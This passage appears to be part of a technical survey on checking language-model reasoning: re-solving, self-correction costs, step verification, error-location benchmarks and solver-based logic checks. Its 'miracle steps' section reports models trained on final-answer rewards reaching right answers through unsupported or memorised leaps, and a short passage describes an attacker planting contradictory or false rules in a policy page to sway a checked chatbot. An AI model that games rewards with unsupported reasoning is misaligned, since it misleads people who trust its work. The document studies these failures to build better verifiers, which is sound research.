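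MirageCheck separated right answers from wrong ones better than the other checks, accepting right answers about 22 percentage points more often than wrong ones. But it rejected 38% of right answers, more than twice as many as the plain check. On the MedXpert-QA set, its balanced accuracy was 51.75%, no better than the plain check's 52.00% and close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

All these checks may work unusually badly on medical images. Jin and colleagues compared samples of medical and general image questions and found that five models accepted wrong answers to the medical ones 22 to 34 percentage points more often. A larger model solving a word problem has more ways to vary its approach, and its arithmetic mistakes are less likely to recur. The 79% is best read as a warning about mistakes of perception rather than an estimate for mathematics.

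### A wrong second solution

Blind re-solving rejects a right answer when the second solver is wrong. An ordinary check can fail in the same way, because many verifiers solve the problem without being told to. Zhou and colleagues give an example in which Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The chance that the bags end up with the same contents is 1/3, because Bob chooses from six balls and can return either of the two that match in colour.

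A small model got this right, but GPT-4o rejected its answer. GPT-4o claimed that only one specific ball would work, so the probability was 1/5. That conclusion doesn't follow even from GPT-4o's own argument, because one ball out of six would give a probability of 1/6.

Zhou and colleagues looked for this pattern across 12 benchmarks, with 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 problems in everyday language. They had 15 models each write 64 solutions to every problem, and measured how easy the problem was by the average share of correct solutions. They then sampled 5,000 correct solutions at each level of difficulty and examined GPT-4o's verdicts on them. They used GPT-4.1-mini to look for signs that GPT-4o had worked out its own answer, and for mistakes in that work.

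On hard problems, 39.1% of the false rejections contained a mistake in GPT-4o's own solution. Such mistakes became more common as problems got harder, which helps explain why verifiers recognise right answers less reliably on hard problems. However, GPT-4.1-mini was instructed to count any reasoning that contradicted the reference answer as a mistake. A verifier that rejects a right answer will usually write something that contradicts it, so the 39.1% may partly measure how often GPT-4o attempted a solution.

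On multiple-choice questions, a solver that is usually wrong can make a worse verifier than a coin. Suppose a question has *k* options and the verifier always chooses one of the wrong ones at random. It then rejects every right answer. If the candidate answer is also wrong, the verifier chooses the same option with probability 1/(*k* − 1), and otherwise rejects it. The balanced accuracy is therefore

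$$\frac{1}{2}\left(0 + \frac{k-2}{k-1}\right) = \frac{k-2}{2(k-1)}$$

This is 25% for three options and about 44% for ten. Zhou and colleagues suggest this explanation for the balanced accuracies below 50% that they found on hard language problems, some of which have only three options. They did not see the same drop on the ten-option knowledge questions.

The verifier should probably be able to solve the problem itself. Krumdick and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, found that a judge's performance depends significantly on whether it can answer the question. Zhou and colleagues also found that better solvers are generally better verifiers, but the relationship was strong only for problems of medium difficulty. On one group of hard problems, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, but both verified with a balanced accuracy of about 70%. On the easiest problems, Qwen2.5-7B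 and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly everything, but their balanced accuracies differed by about 10 points.

The verifiers in these tests could read the solution they were judging. A blind solver works without seeing it, so the check depends more directly on the solver's own accuracy.

### Wrong solutions that read well

Hiding the solution should help most when the solution is wrong but convincing. Zhou and colleagues found that strong solvers produce many such solutions. When Qwen2.5-72B checked mathematics solutions, it rejected 68% of the wrong ones written by Llama-3.1-8B, a weak solver, but only 17% of those written by Qwen3-32B, a strong one. The comparison used only problems that every model had failed at least once, so the difference can't simply come from the strong solver failing on different problems.

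The weaker models' wrong solutions often contained errors that a verifier could spot without knowing the answer. In one problem, two people each choose a number from the first six primes, and the question asks for the chance that the sum is even. Llama-3.1-8B correctly noted that choosing 2 and an odd prime gives an odd sum, but then counted that case as even and concluded that the sum is always even. A strong solver is more likely to overlook a case early and then reason consistently. In an analysis of 98,782 wrong solutions, obvious faults such as contradictions, bad arithmetic and missing answers became less common as the solvers became more capable.

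Zhou and colleagues also tried prompting the verifier to solve the problem first and then refer to its own solution when judging. The main patterns remained with Qwen2.5-72B as the verifier. It still recognised right answers more reliably on easier problems and caught fewer mistakes from strong solvers than from weak ones.

The other model's solution was in the prompt while the verifier wrote its own, so this is not quite a test of blind re-solving. Zheng and colleagues had seen GPT-4 copy mistakes in the same arrangement, so anchoring may be part of the reason the pattern persisted. Another possibility is that strong solvers fail mostly on misleading problems, where a second solver would make the same mistake with or without the first solution. Two Qwen3 models also caught fewer mistakes from strong solvers, even with extended reasoning switched on.

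A blind solver also loses any useful work in the written solution. *Hard2Verify* (2025) compared how well three models wrote solutions to difficult mathematics problems with how well they checked those same solutions. Human annotators had marked each step as right or wrong. On nearly all problems, a model judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. *Hard2Verify* takes this as a sign that checking tends to be easier than solving.

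That comparison is less favourable to checking than it looks. If 70% of the steps in a solution are right, a verifier that accepts every step will agree with the annotators on 70% of them. A model that beats the share of right steps has done better than accepting everything, but it may still be poor at finding mistakes.

### When a second attempt replaces a right answer

Rejecting a right answer does more damage if the system then replaces it. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., 2024) made this problem prominent. It found that models without outside feedback can turn right answers into wrong ones when they try to correct themselves.

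In *Think Again or Think Longer?*, Dip, Zhou and Zhang (2026) measured how often this happens and how much computation the extra attempts use. They tested Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model. On the second pass, the model saw its first attempt and had to make at least two checks before changing the answer. It could substitute the answer into the problem, check the units or size of the result, or solve the problem independently. The experiment therefore tested a mixture of methods rather than just solving the problem again without seeing the first attempt.

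The experiments compared the second pass with other ways to use tokens, such as raising the length limit on the first attempt from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens. "Selective" means that a small model predicted from the first attempt whether a second pass was likely to help.

| Test and method | Accuracy | Right answers made wrong | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MATH500** (competition mathematics) | | | |
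| One attempt | 59.0% | – | 4,313 |
| Second pass on every question | 75.5% | 2.2% | 8,125 |
| Selective second pass | 76.3% | 1.0% | 7,104 |
| Longer first attempt | 76.0% | – | 5,124 |
| **GSM8K** (grade-school word problems) | | | |
| One attempt | 93.4% | – | 1,180 |
| Second pass on every question | 93.4% | 1.25% | 2,932 |
| Selective second pass | 94.5% | 0% | 1,335 |
| Longer first attempt | 94.5% | – | 1,157 |
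| **CommonsenseQA** (everyday knowledge) | | | |
| One attempt | 76.5% | – | 2,234 |
| Second pass on every question | 72.3% | 5.9% | 4,794 |
| Vote among five attempts | 78.4% | 1.6% | 11,343 |

Solving the problem again produced a large gain on MATH500, but many of the first attempts had failed because they reached the length limit. The second pass gave the model a chance to finish them, and allowing a longer first attempt worked just as well.

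On GSM8K, 38 of the 1,319 attempts reached the length limit before finishing. The second pass raised accuracy on those from 15.8% to 52.6%, but lowered it from 95.7% to 94.6% on the 1,281 attempts that had finished. These effects cancelled out, so overall accuracy stayed at 93.4% while the amount of computation more than doubled.

The second pass did the most harm on CommonsenseQA. It turned right answers into wrong ones on 5.9% of questions and corrected wrong answers on only about 1.8%. Everyday questions are harder than equations to check by substitution or calculation, and a model that looks for a reason to doubt a plausible answer can usually find one.

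Checking only some questions avoided much of the damage. On GSM8K, the system gave a second pass to 3.0% of questions. A simple formula chose them almost as well as a separate language model did, using features such as whether the first attempt had finished and how long it was. The selection rule probably found mostly unfinished attempts, which makes it useful for saving money, but it may offer little protection against a complete, confidently worded solution that is wrong.

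Repeating the cycle of checking and answering again doesn't necessarily improve accuracy. Jin and colleagues ran five rounds in which a model answered a medical question, checked its answer, and used the result as feedback for its next attempt. Average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. Depending on the question set, 67% to 96% of the initially wrong answers were still wrong at the end and had passed the check. When MirageCheck replaced the plain check, accuracy ended at 41.3%, which avoided the decline but was almost no improvement after five rounds.

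### What another attempt costs

In Dip and colleagues' experiments on MATH500, allowing a longer first attempt raised accuracy by 17.0 points and used about 800 extra tokens per question, while a second pass on every question raised it by 16.5 points and used about 3,800. On GSM8K, the longer limit reduced the average number of tokens used, because fewer attempts stopped early and needed another call to extract an answer. When accuracy is the only goal, they recommend adjusting the length of the first attempt before adding a check. A separate check is still useful when someone needs a record of what the system tested or wants to limit how often right answers are changed.

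The vote on CommonsenseQA is the closest of these methods to solving the problem again, since each attempt starts from the question alone. It gained 1.9 points on a test where a second pass over the first attempt made results worse, but it took a lot of extra tokens (about 9,100).

A strong model also uses more tokens to solve a problem again than to check a solution. Zhou and colleagues compared the two on 181 mathematics problems of moderate difficulty. Working alone, Qwen3-4B was right 93.8% of the time, and GPT-4o was right 95.2% of the time, using 482 tokens per problem. When Qwen3-4B solved the problems and GPT-4o filtered out solutions it judged wrong, 95.4% of the remaining solutions were right. GPT-4o used 193 tokens to check each solution, about 40% of what it used to solve a problem.

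A user who has already paid for GPT-4o's full solution could simply use its answer. Comparing it with the cheaper model's answer is useful mainly for finding disagreements, where neither answer is safe to use without further checking. Finding these matters more in medicine or engineering than in a system that has to give its best guess to every question.

Extra attempts are also of limited use if the system can't tell which one is right. On CommonsenseQA, at least one of the five attempts was right on 85.2% of questions, but the vote was right on only 78.4%. The gap also exists for the most capable models. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues, 2026) cites results on Terminal-Bench 4, a benchmark of tasks for AI agents. With five attempts instead of one, the chance of at least one success rose by 13.0 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-6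 Astra and by 20.9 for Anthropic's Fable 5.1.

Buvanesh and colleagues studied why models struggle to pick out their own successes. They had a model score many of its solutions to the same problem, and looked at pairs made up of one right solution and one wrong one. Let *p* be the chance that the wrong solution scores at least as high as the right one. This error can be split into two parts:

$$p = p^2 + p(1-p)$$

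They call $p^2$ the squared bias and $p(1-p)$ the variance. Variance is high when the model sometimes ranks the pair one way and sometimes the other. It is zero when the model always ranks the pair the same way, even if that ranking is wrong.

Suppose the model misranks one pair of solutions 30% of the time and another pair 70% of the time. The average error is 50%, of which 29 points are squared bias and 21 are variance. If the model instead scores each solution many times and averages the scores, it will typically rank the first pair correctly every time and the second wrongly every time. This removes the variance, but the average error is still 50%, all of it squared bias.

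The experiments showed a similar but weaker pattern. Buvanesh and colleagues tested two models, Qwen3.5-4B and GPT-OSS-20B, on mathematics, programming and puzzles. As they increased the amount of repeated scoring, the variance generally kept falling, while the bias fell at first and then levelled off. Extrapolating beyond the amounts of scoring they tested, they estimated that bias would eventually make up between 91% and 99% of the remaining error. These results concern a model ranking solutions it can see, not one solving the problem without seeing a solution. But voting among fresh attempts also doesn't remove a misconception the model consistently holds.

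How the model compares solutions can matter more than how often it does so. Buvanesh and colleagues shuffled the solutions into random groups of four and had the model score the solutions in each group together. On the mathematics and puzzle problems, this selected the right answer 2 to 7 percentage points more often than the best competing method, and it matched that method's peak accuracy at 17–41% lower cost. On the programming problems, the two methods had about the same peak accuracy. Even with group scoring, the 128 solutions included a right one an average of 14.3 percentage points more often than the model chose one.

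## Experiments that check each step in ordinary language

Working backward and solving again both test a candidate answer, while a step check tests the reasoning chain behind it. The check first identifies which premises and earlier steps each step uses. A verifier, usually a language model, then reads only the step and the statements it uses, and judges whether the step follows from them. The chain passes only if the verifier accepts every step.

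Suppose Maria buys 4 boxes of 12 pencils, gives away 9, and divides the rest equally among 3 jars. The question asks how many pencils go in each jar, and the right answer is 13. A model writes this chain instead:

| Step | What it uses | Does it follow? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. 4 boxes of 12 make 48 pencils | Number of boxes, box size | Yes |
| 2. Maria gives 9 pencils to each of two friends, so she gives away 18 | The 9 pencils | No |
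| 3. 48 − 18 leaves 30 pencils | Steps 1 and 2 | Yes |
| 4. 30 ÷ 3 puts 10 pencils in each jar | Step 3, number of jars | Yes |

Step 1 is sound. Step 2 is unsupported because the question doesn't mention two friends. Steps 3 and 4 follow from their premises, but both depend on step 2, so they are unsupported too.

If the verifier catches the error in step 2, the chain fails, and the results for the later steps hardly matter. If the verifier misses the error, steps 3 and 4 don't give it another chance to catch it, because their only flaw is that they build on step 2.

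### Showing the verifier only what a step needs

In *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ling, Fang and colleagues (2023) first gave GPT-3.5 whole chains of reasoning to check. The chains came from six sets of problems, with 50 valid and 50 flawed chains from each. The model accepted 97% of the valid chains but caught only 7% of the flawed ones, so it did little better than it would have by accepting every chain.

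They suspected that irrelevant text was distracting the model, so they had it write its solutions in a format called Natural Program, which numbers the premises in the question and makes each step cite the numbers of the statements it uses. The verifier then receives only one step and the statements that step cites, though it can still use common knowledge, such as the number of days in November.

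| What the verifier saw | Valid chains accepted | Flawed chains caught |
|---|---|---|
| Whole chain, two worked examples | 97% | 7% |
| One step with all earlier statements, one worked example | 66% | 48% |
| One step with cited statements, no worked example | 75% | 31% |
| One step with cited statements, one worked example | 85% | 54% |

Leaving out the irrelevant statements and adding a worked example each improved both figures. These figures are averages, and the results varied widely between tasks. On GSM8K, the verifier accepted 84% of valid chains and caught 84% of flawed ones. On the task of joining the last letters of words, it caught only 6% of flawed chains, perhaps because each step depends on all the earlier ones, so there is little to leave out.

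Requiring a model to cite its premises also means that a correct answer can be rejected because a citation is incomplete. In one problem, 0.81 inches of rain fell in March, and April had 0.35 inches less. The model correctly subtracted 0.35 from 0.81, but it cited only the statement about April. The step doesn't follow without the March figure, so the verifier rejected it. Ling and colleagues count this as catching an error because the model left out a premise it had used, though it is a false rejection if only the final answer matters. When they filtered out rejected chains before taking a vote, final accuracy fell slightly, and they attribute much of the fall to cases like this.

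The verifier can still miss misreadings of the question. In one problem, Melanie has 10 quarters and 17 pennies, and her parents give her more pennies. The question is how many pennies she has. The model converted the quarters to 250 pennies and counted those too, and the verifier accepted this. As with Joan's dimes, catching the error requires understanding what the question means by a coin, and checking one step at a time doesn't help with that.

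Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, used ordinary reasoning chains instead of a special format and had a model identify afterwards which earlier statements each step relied on. An extra premise does little harm, but a missing one can make a sound step look unsupported. GPT-4o found 90–94% of the premises, depending on the set of problems. The reference labels came from another model, o1-preview. Two of the researchers reviewed 71 samples and disagreed with o1-preview's premises in 4 and with its error labels in 5.

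The verifier first checks a step's arithmetic without looking at the premises, then checks the step's logic against them. A program follows the links between steps and labels a valid step an "accumulation error" if any of its premises is faulty. In Maria's chain, steps 3 and 4 would both get this label. The table shows how often each type of step got the right label in GSM8K chains that had reached a wrong answer.

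| Model and what it saw | Sound steps | Steps with their own error | Steps that inherit an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, everything so far | 96.8% | 60.9% | 12.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, premises only | 88.8% | 75.3% | 57.5% |
| GPT-4o, everything so far | 95.8% | 48.2% | 13.2% |
| GPT-4o, premises only | 94.2% | 55.1% | 44.9% |

Accuracy improves most on inherited errors, because a program now handles them and the model had handled them badly. Accuracy falls on sound steps, especially for small models. In MATH chains that reached the right answer, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 90.6% to 51.0%, while GPT-4o's fell from 98.6% to 91.8%. The links between steps probably make this worse, since wrongly rejecting one step also rejects every later step that depends on it.

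Mukherjee and colleagues also had GPT-4o insert errors into correct chains and adjust the later steps to match. Verifiers labelled steps more accurately in these chains than in chains with a model's own mistakes. Given only each step's premises as context, GPT-4o labelled 86.7% of steps correctly in the altered GSM8K chains, compared with 65.2% in the naturally wrong ones. A test made from inserted errors can therefore overstate how well a verifier handles a model's own mistakes.

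### When earlier steps are uncertain

A verifier often can't determine for certain whether a step is sound, so it's hard to decide whether later steps may use it. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) proposes ARES, a method that carries this uncertainty forward to later steps. ARES uses a language model to estimate the probability that a set of statements supports a step.

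ARES goes through the chain many times. On each run, it starts with the premises in the question and estimates the probability that step 1 follows from them. It keeps step 1 with that probability and otherwise discards it. It then judges step 2 using only the statements it has kept, and continues to the end. The score of step *k* is its average over *N* runs:

$$\hat{\tau}_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} E\big(K_k^{(i)}, s_k\big)$$

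Here $K_k^{(i)}$ is the set of statements kept in run *i* before step $s_k$, and *E* is the model's estimate of whether those statements support $s_k$.

In Maria's chain, suppose the model gives step 2 a probability of 0.1, and gives step 3 a probability of 0.95 when step 2 is available and zero when it isn't. Step 3's average score is then 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095. If step 4 depends on step 3 in the same way, its score is about 0.09. Step 1 keeps its high score because it doesn't depend on step 2.

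For a chain of ten steps, 265 runs are guaranteed to bring all ten scores within 0.1 of their exact values with 90% probability. These exact values are the ones implied by the language model's own judgements, so if the model wrongly judges that step 2 follows, more runs will only estimate the wrong score more precisely.

ARES did best on chains built to test inherited errors. In these synthetic puzzles, a model derives symbols from made-up rules such as "H3 → AZ", and the researchers remove a rule so that one step has no support. In one example, a chain uses AZ → SG, which is not one of the puzzle's rules, then correctly applies SG → C6, which is. ARES gave both steps zero, while a judge that read the whole chain at once rejected the use of AZ → SG but gave the next step full marks.

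With GPT-4o-mini as the underlying model, ARES had a macro-F1 score of 90.3% on these puzzles, compared with 62.8% for the whole-chain judge. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to sound and unsound steps and penalises both missed errors and false alarms. On chains of up to 50 steps, ARES stayed at 89% or above, while the other methods fell to between 30% and 40%.

The advantage was much less consistent on more natural mathematics. On PRMBench, ARES scored 64.0% and the whole-chain judge 64.3%. On DeltaBench, which has very long chains, ARES scored 70.8% and the judge only 38.1%, but a simpler method that checked each step against all the earlier ones scored 69.9%. With a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, ARES scored lower than the whole-chain judge on PRMBench and lower than other simple methods on DeltaBench. You and colleagues note that inherited errors are limited in these natural chains and not always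 labelled. The puzzles show that ARES can trace an error through a chain, but this probably helps less with ordinary mistakes than the puzzle results suggest.

### Finding the first mistake

Many benchmarks avoid the problem of inherited faults by asking only for the first mistake. Tyen and colleagues (2024) did early work on this approach. Mukherjee and colleagues cite that work among studies showing that language models struggle to find reasoning errors without an external verifier.

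*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 solutions to problems ranging from grade-school arithmetic to mathematical olympiads. Twelve open models wrote the solutions, half of which reached the right answer. Experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics marked the earliest error in each solution or marked the whole solution correct. Three experts checked each solution, and the researchers brought in up to two more if the first three disagreed. They discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three experts agreed.

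A verifier must name the first faulty step or report that there isn't one. If *a* is its accuracy on flawed solutions and *b* its accuracy on sound ones, its score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

A verifier that accepts everything has *a* = 0 and scores zero, whereas a plain average would give it 50%.

| Verifier | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
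| Step scorer trained on human labels | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 88.0 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
| o1-mini | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

Every verifier did worse on olympiad problems than on grade-school ones, though the reasoning model o1-mini declined much less than the others. Math-Shepherd and the scorer trained on human labels are process reward models, which are models trained to score individual steps. Math-Shepherd's training labels rate a step by how often continuing from it leads to the right answer. A bad step can therefore get a high rating if models tend to reach the right answer anyway, which may be one reason Math-Shepherd did so poorly.

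These scores can't be converted directly into false acceptance rates, because *ProcessBench* also counts it as a failure when a verifier rejects a flawed solution but names the wrong step. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) treats naming the wrong step as a separate kind of mistake.

Newer models do well on the easier problems. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) reports a test of Claude Opus 5.5 on 200 solutions from the GSM8K and MATH parts of the benchmark. The model located the first error exactly in 85 of 100 flawed solutions, came within one step in 94, and accepted 97 of 100 sound ones. This equals a score of about 91, close to o1-mini's on the same two parts. But the test gave the model a reference solution and the right answer, so the comparison doesn't show how well it checks solutions unaided.

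Research has since moved toward full proofs, where finding a bad line may not be enough. Of the 94 failures by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to prove a result in *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), 41 were errors of strategy and only 27.7% were errors of reasoning. The same paper found that current verifiers have trouble with faults that appear only in the argument as a whole. For example, every step of a proof can be valid even though the proof establishes something weaker than the problem requires. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), which checks proofs block by block, therefore adds a separate test of whether the proof addresses the assigned problem. In its tests on research mathematics, the verifier also looks up cited definitions and searches for counterexamples.

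### Right answers with broken reasoning

A step check can reject a chain of reasoning whose final answer is right. In an example from Ling and colleagues, the question is how much more likely Jerry is to roll a number above 3 on a six-sided die than to roll two even numbers in a row. The chances are 50% and 25%, so the answer is 25%. GPT-3.5 counted only two numbers above 3, which gave 1/3, and only three ways to roll two even numbers, which gave 1/12. The difference between these two wrong probabilities is 1/4, which is the correct answer.

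A backward check or a second solution should accept this answer, because neither uses the chain of reasoning. A step check has to judge the claim that two of the numbers on a die are above 3, and a competent verifier will reject it because three are.

On hard problems, solutions with the right final answer often contain a faulty step. Among such solutions in *ProcessBench*, the experts found a faulty step in 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. A perfect step check would reject about half of the right answers on Omni-MATH. These solutions came from models released in 2024 or earlier, but the problem also occurs in a newer model. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that in 1,000 solutions by Qwen3-8B, 18.2% of the steps leading to right answers were wrong.

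Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, looked at how models reach right answers by bad routes. They studied a small Qwen model that had learned from rewards for correct final answers, whatever the reasoning. Four annotators helped sort its faulty solutions into six types:

| Fault | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored condition | Divides by *x* without checking that *x* isn't zero | 34 |
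| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralisation | Tests *n* = 1, 2 and 3, then claims a rule for every *n* | 21 |
| Miracle step | Writes *x* = 1003 after confused working, with no derivation | 21 |
| Unproved assumption | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral | 18 |
| Harmless error | Finds −5 instead of 5, when only the absolute value matters | 15 |

In one solution, the model had to find every pair of functions that satisfies an equation for all positive integers. It tried two pairs, found that neither worked, and then simply wrote down the right pair. It tested that pair for *n* = 1 and declared that it worked for every *n*.

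One explanation for miracle steps is that the model memorized the answer during training. To test this, Mang and colleagues asked a model to answer problems without working through them and collected its 64 most likely answers. The right answer was among them for 33–73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. It was among them for 83% of problems whose solutions had miracle steps, compared with 63% of those whose solutions had other faults. The difference fits the memorization explanation, though the researchers acknowledge that it is only a correlation.

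If they are right, the same model may repeat a remembered answer when asked to solve the problem again. The two attempts would agree and be correct, but that wouldn't show that the model can solve a similar problem whose answer it hasn't seen.

Stronger models also reached right answers by faulty reasoning. On 32 questions that the small model had answered correctly only by faulty reasoning, GPT-5 got 29 right, 4 of them by faulty reasoning, and o4-mini got 25 right, 12 of them by faulty reasoning. The researchers chose these questions because they were likely to produce this problem, so the rates would probably be lower on other questions.

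Spotting these solutions is harder than the die example suggests. A process reward model detected them with an F1 score of only 0.381. Qwen3-4B scored 0.549 when the prompt described the six types of fault. A model trained to grade each solution against a list of requirements for that problem scored 0.693. Using its grades as the reward in training cut miracle steps from 175 to 50. Harmless errors rose from 67 to 118, perhaps because the model trained this way wrote out more of its working and so had more chances to make mistakes.

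### Small error rates over many steps

A verifier that rarely makes a mistake on one step can still make many mistakes on whole chains. Suppose it falsely rejects a sound step with probability *r*, independently of its other verdicts. The chance that it rejects a sound chain of *n* steps is

$$1 - (1-r)^n$$

If a checker wrongly rejects 2% of sound steps, it rejects 9.6% of sound 5-step chains, 18.3% of 10-step chains, 33.2% of 20-step chains and 63.6% of 50-step chains. To keep false rejections below 5% on 20-step chains, it could wrongly reject only about 0.26% of sound steps. A proof assistant can apply formal rules that reliably, but only after someone has translated the chain into its language.

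Real verdicts on the steps of a chain are unlikely to be independent. A verifier that has trouble with a chain's notation may wrongly reject several of its steps, so its false rejections will cluster in fewer chains. If it wrongly rejects 2% of sound steps, the share of sound 20-step chains it rejects could range from 2%, if it rejects either every step of a chain or none, to 40%, if no chain contains more than one false rejection.

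Wrongly rejecting sound steps can, however, reduce false acceptance of faulty chains. Suppose a 20-step chain has one faulty step, which the verifier misses 30% of the time, and every later step follows from it. If the verifier passes each of the 19 other steps 98% of the time, it accepts the chain 0.3 × 0.98¹⁹ ≈ 20% of the time. About 10% of the time, it misses the fault but still rejects the chain because it wrongly rejects a sound step.

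Length doesn't make an acceptance less trustworthy in this model. If 60% of chains are sound and the rest have one faulty step, the share of accepted chains that are sound is

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.98^{n}}{0.6 \times 0.98^{n} + 0.4 \times 0.3 \times 0.98^{n-1}} = \frac{0.6 \times 0.98}{0.6 \times 0.98 + 0.4 \times 0.3} \approx 83\%$$

whatever *n* is. The longer the chains, the more sound ones the verifier throws away, but the ones it keeps are just as likely to be sound.

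Taking several verdicts on each step should help. If the verdicts were independent, a majority of three would reduce a 2% false rejection rate per step to about 0.12%, and the verifier would reject only 2.3% of sound 20-step chains. The benefit can be much smaller because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. When Ling and colleagues increased the number of verdicts per step from one to ten on the AddSub problems, the share of correct solutions accepted rose only from 86% to 92%.

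*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* uses a different method, OSVerify, aiming to reject few valid solutions. OSVerify separates looking for errors from deciding whether they matter. A model divides the solution in half, then divides each half again, and looks for errors in the whole and in every part. A second prompt then has a model judge whether each suspected error is real and, if so, serious enough to invalidate the solution. The model makes this judgement 16 times for each suspected error. The solution's rejection score is the highest share of "serious" verdicts that any suspected error received.

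It is acceptable for the search to raise many false alarms, because the later judgements should dismiss most of them. These judgements are also easier. On a set of research-level proofs, the same model was much better at telling serious errors from other suspected errors than at telling invalid solutions from valid ones.

The table shows how many invalid solutions each method rejected when it was allowed to reject at most 5% of valid ones. All three methods used the model gpt-oss-120b.

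| Method | Putnam100 | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of 16 verdicts on the whole solution | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| OSVerify with extra training for the second stage | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |

The researchers chose the cut-off scores using the same valid solutions on which they measured false rejections, so those cut-offs could reject more than 5% of valid solutions on new problems. Under a stricter limit that allowed no valid Putnam100 solution to be rejected, OSVerify without extra training rejected no invalid ones either.

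Unlike the earlier step checks, OSVerify also gives the model the full problem and solution every time, because part of a proof can look wrong when a definition or assumption from elsewhere is missing. Ling and colleagues and Mukherjee and colleagues got better results by removing context, but they worked with older models and mostly short problems, where the surrounding text was mainly a distraction. In a long proof, it is harder to be sure that nothing relevant has been left out.

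Using stronger models, OSVerify found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI mathematics preprints it reviewed, and human experts confirmed the mistakes. The main conclusions still held after revision. A verifier that rejected every paper with a faulty step would have rejected all 11, so OSVerify has to judge how serious an error is as well as whether it is real.

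## Translating the reasoning into logic that a program can check

A language model that checks another model's steps can make reasoning mistakes too, so some researchers check the logic with a solver, a program that uses exact rules to determine whether a set of statements can all be true together. A person or a model must first translate the premises and the conclusion into a logical language, which is called formalisation. After that, the solver's verdict doesn't depend on how persuasive the original text was.

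The solver tests a conclusion indirectly. It takes the premises, adds the negation of the conclusion, and looks for a situation in which all of these statements are true. If there is none, the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are, so it follows from them. With *P* for the premises joined together and *C* for the conclusion,

$$P \models C \quad\text{exactly when}\quad P \wedge \neg C \ \text{is unsatisfiable}$$

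"Unsatisfiable" means that no situation makes the statement true. Song and colleagues had a model write programs that tested one answer against the conditions of a question, whereas a solver covers every possible situation at once.

### A returns policy worked by hand

Suppose a shop has two rules about returning a box of pencils. Customers may return an unopened box up to 30 days after buying it, and nobody may return a box after 30 days. Let *U* mean that the box is unopened, *d* the number of days since the purchase, and *R* that the customer may return the box. The rules are then

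$$(U \wedge d \le 30) \rightarrow R \qquad\text{and}\qquad d > 30 \rightarrow \neg R$$

A chatbot tells three customers that they may return their boxes. For each customer, the solver tests the rules and facts twice, once with ¬*R* added and once with *R* added.

| Customer | Facts | Can ¬*R* be true? | Can *R* be true? | The chatbot's claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Unopened, 12 days | No | Yes | Follows |
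| Ben | Unopened, 40 days | Yes | No | Is contradicted |
| Cal | Opened, 12 days | Yes | Yes | Is undetermined |

If Ana may not return her box, the first rule implies that the box is open or more than 30 days old. It is neither, so the claim that she may return it follows. The second rule prohibits a return in Ben's case. Without the second test, the solver couldn't distinguish Ben's case from Cal's, because the claim doesn't follow in either.

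Neither rule applies to Cal. The first rule covers only what happens if the box is unopened, though many people would read "if" as "only if" and assume that the shop won't take back an opened box. A chatbot that told Cal he could not return his box would be making an unsupported claim too.

### Why the premises need a test of their own

Suppose the shop adds a rule that customers can't return sale items, and Ana bought her box in a sale. The first rule lets her return it and the new one doesn't, so the rules and the facts about Ana can't all be true. If the solver adds ¬*R*, the statements are still contradictory, so it reports that *R* follows. It would report the same for ¬*R* and for any other claim.

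Any conclusion follows validly from contradictory premises, which logicians call the principle of explosion. Suppose the premises are that Ana is allowed to return the box and that she is not. If she is allowed to return it, then it is true that either she is allowed to return it or the shop owes her a million dollars. Since she is not allowed to return it, the shop must owe her a million dollars.

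The solver should therefore test whether the premises can all be true together before it tests any conclusion. It should repeat this test for each new set of facts, because the three rules contradict each other only when Ana's facts are added. Without those facts the rules are consistent, since a shop might never sell an unopened box in a sale.

The test also prevents someone from getting every claim accepted by adding one contradictory sentence to the policy page. An attacker can still stop the solver from approving anything, or add a false rule that is consistent with the others, such as one that allows refunds on opened boxes. The solver can't detect that the shop didn't write that rule.

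### Checking a reasoning chain with a solver

*VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to whole reasoning chains outside mathematics. A language model translates each step into logic, and the solver Z3 checks whether the step follows from or contradicts what the chain has already established. If it does neither, the model looks for a missing premise in the question, in a source document or in common sense. The solver then checks that the new premise is consistent with the earlier statements and that the step follows once the premise is added. A chain is valid only if every step passes.

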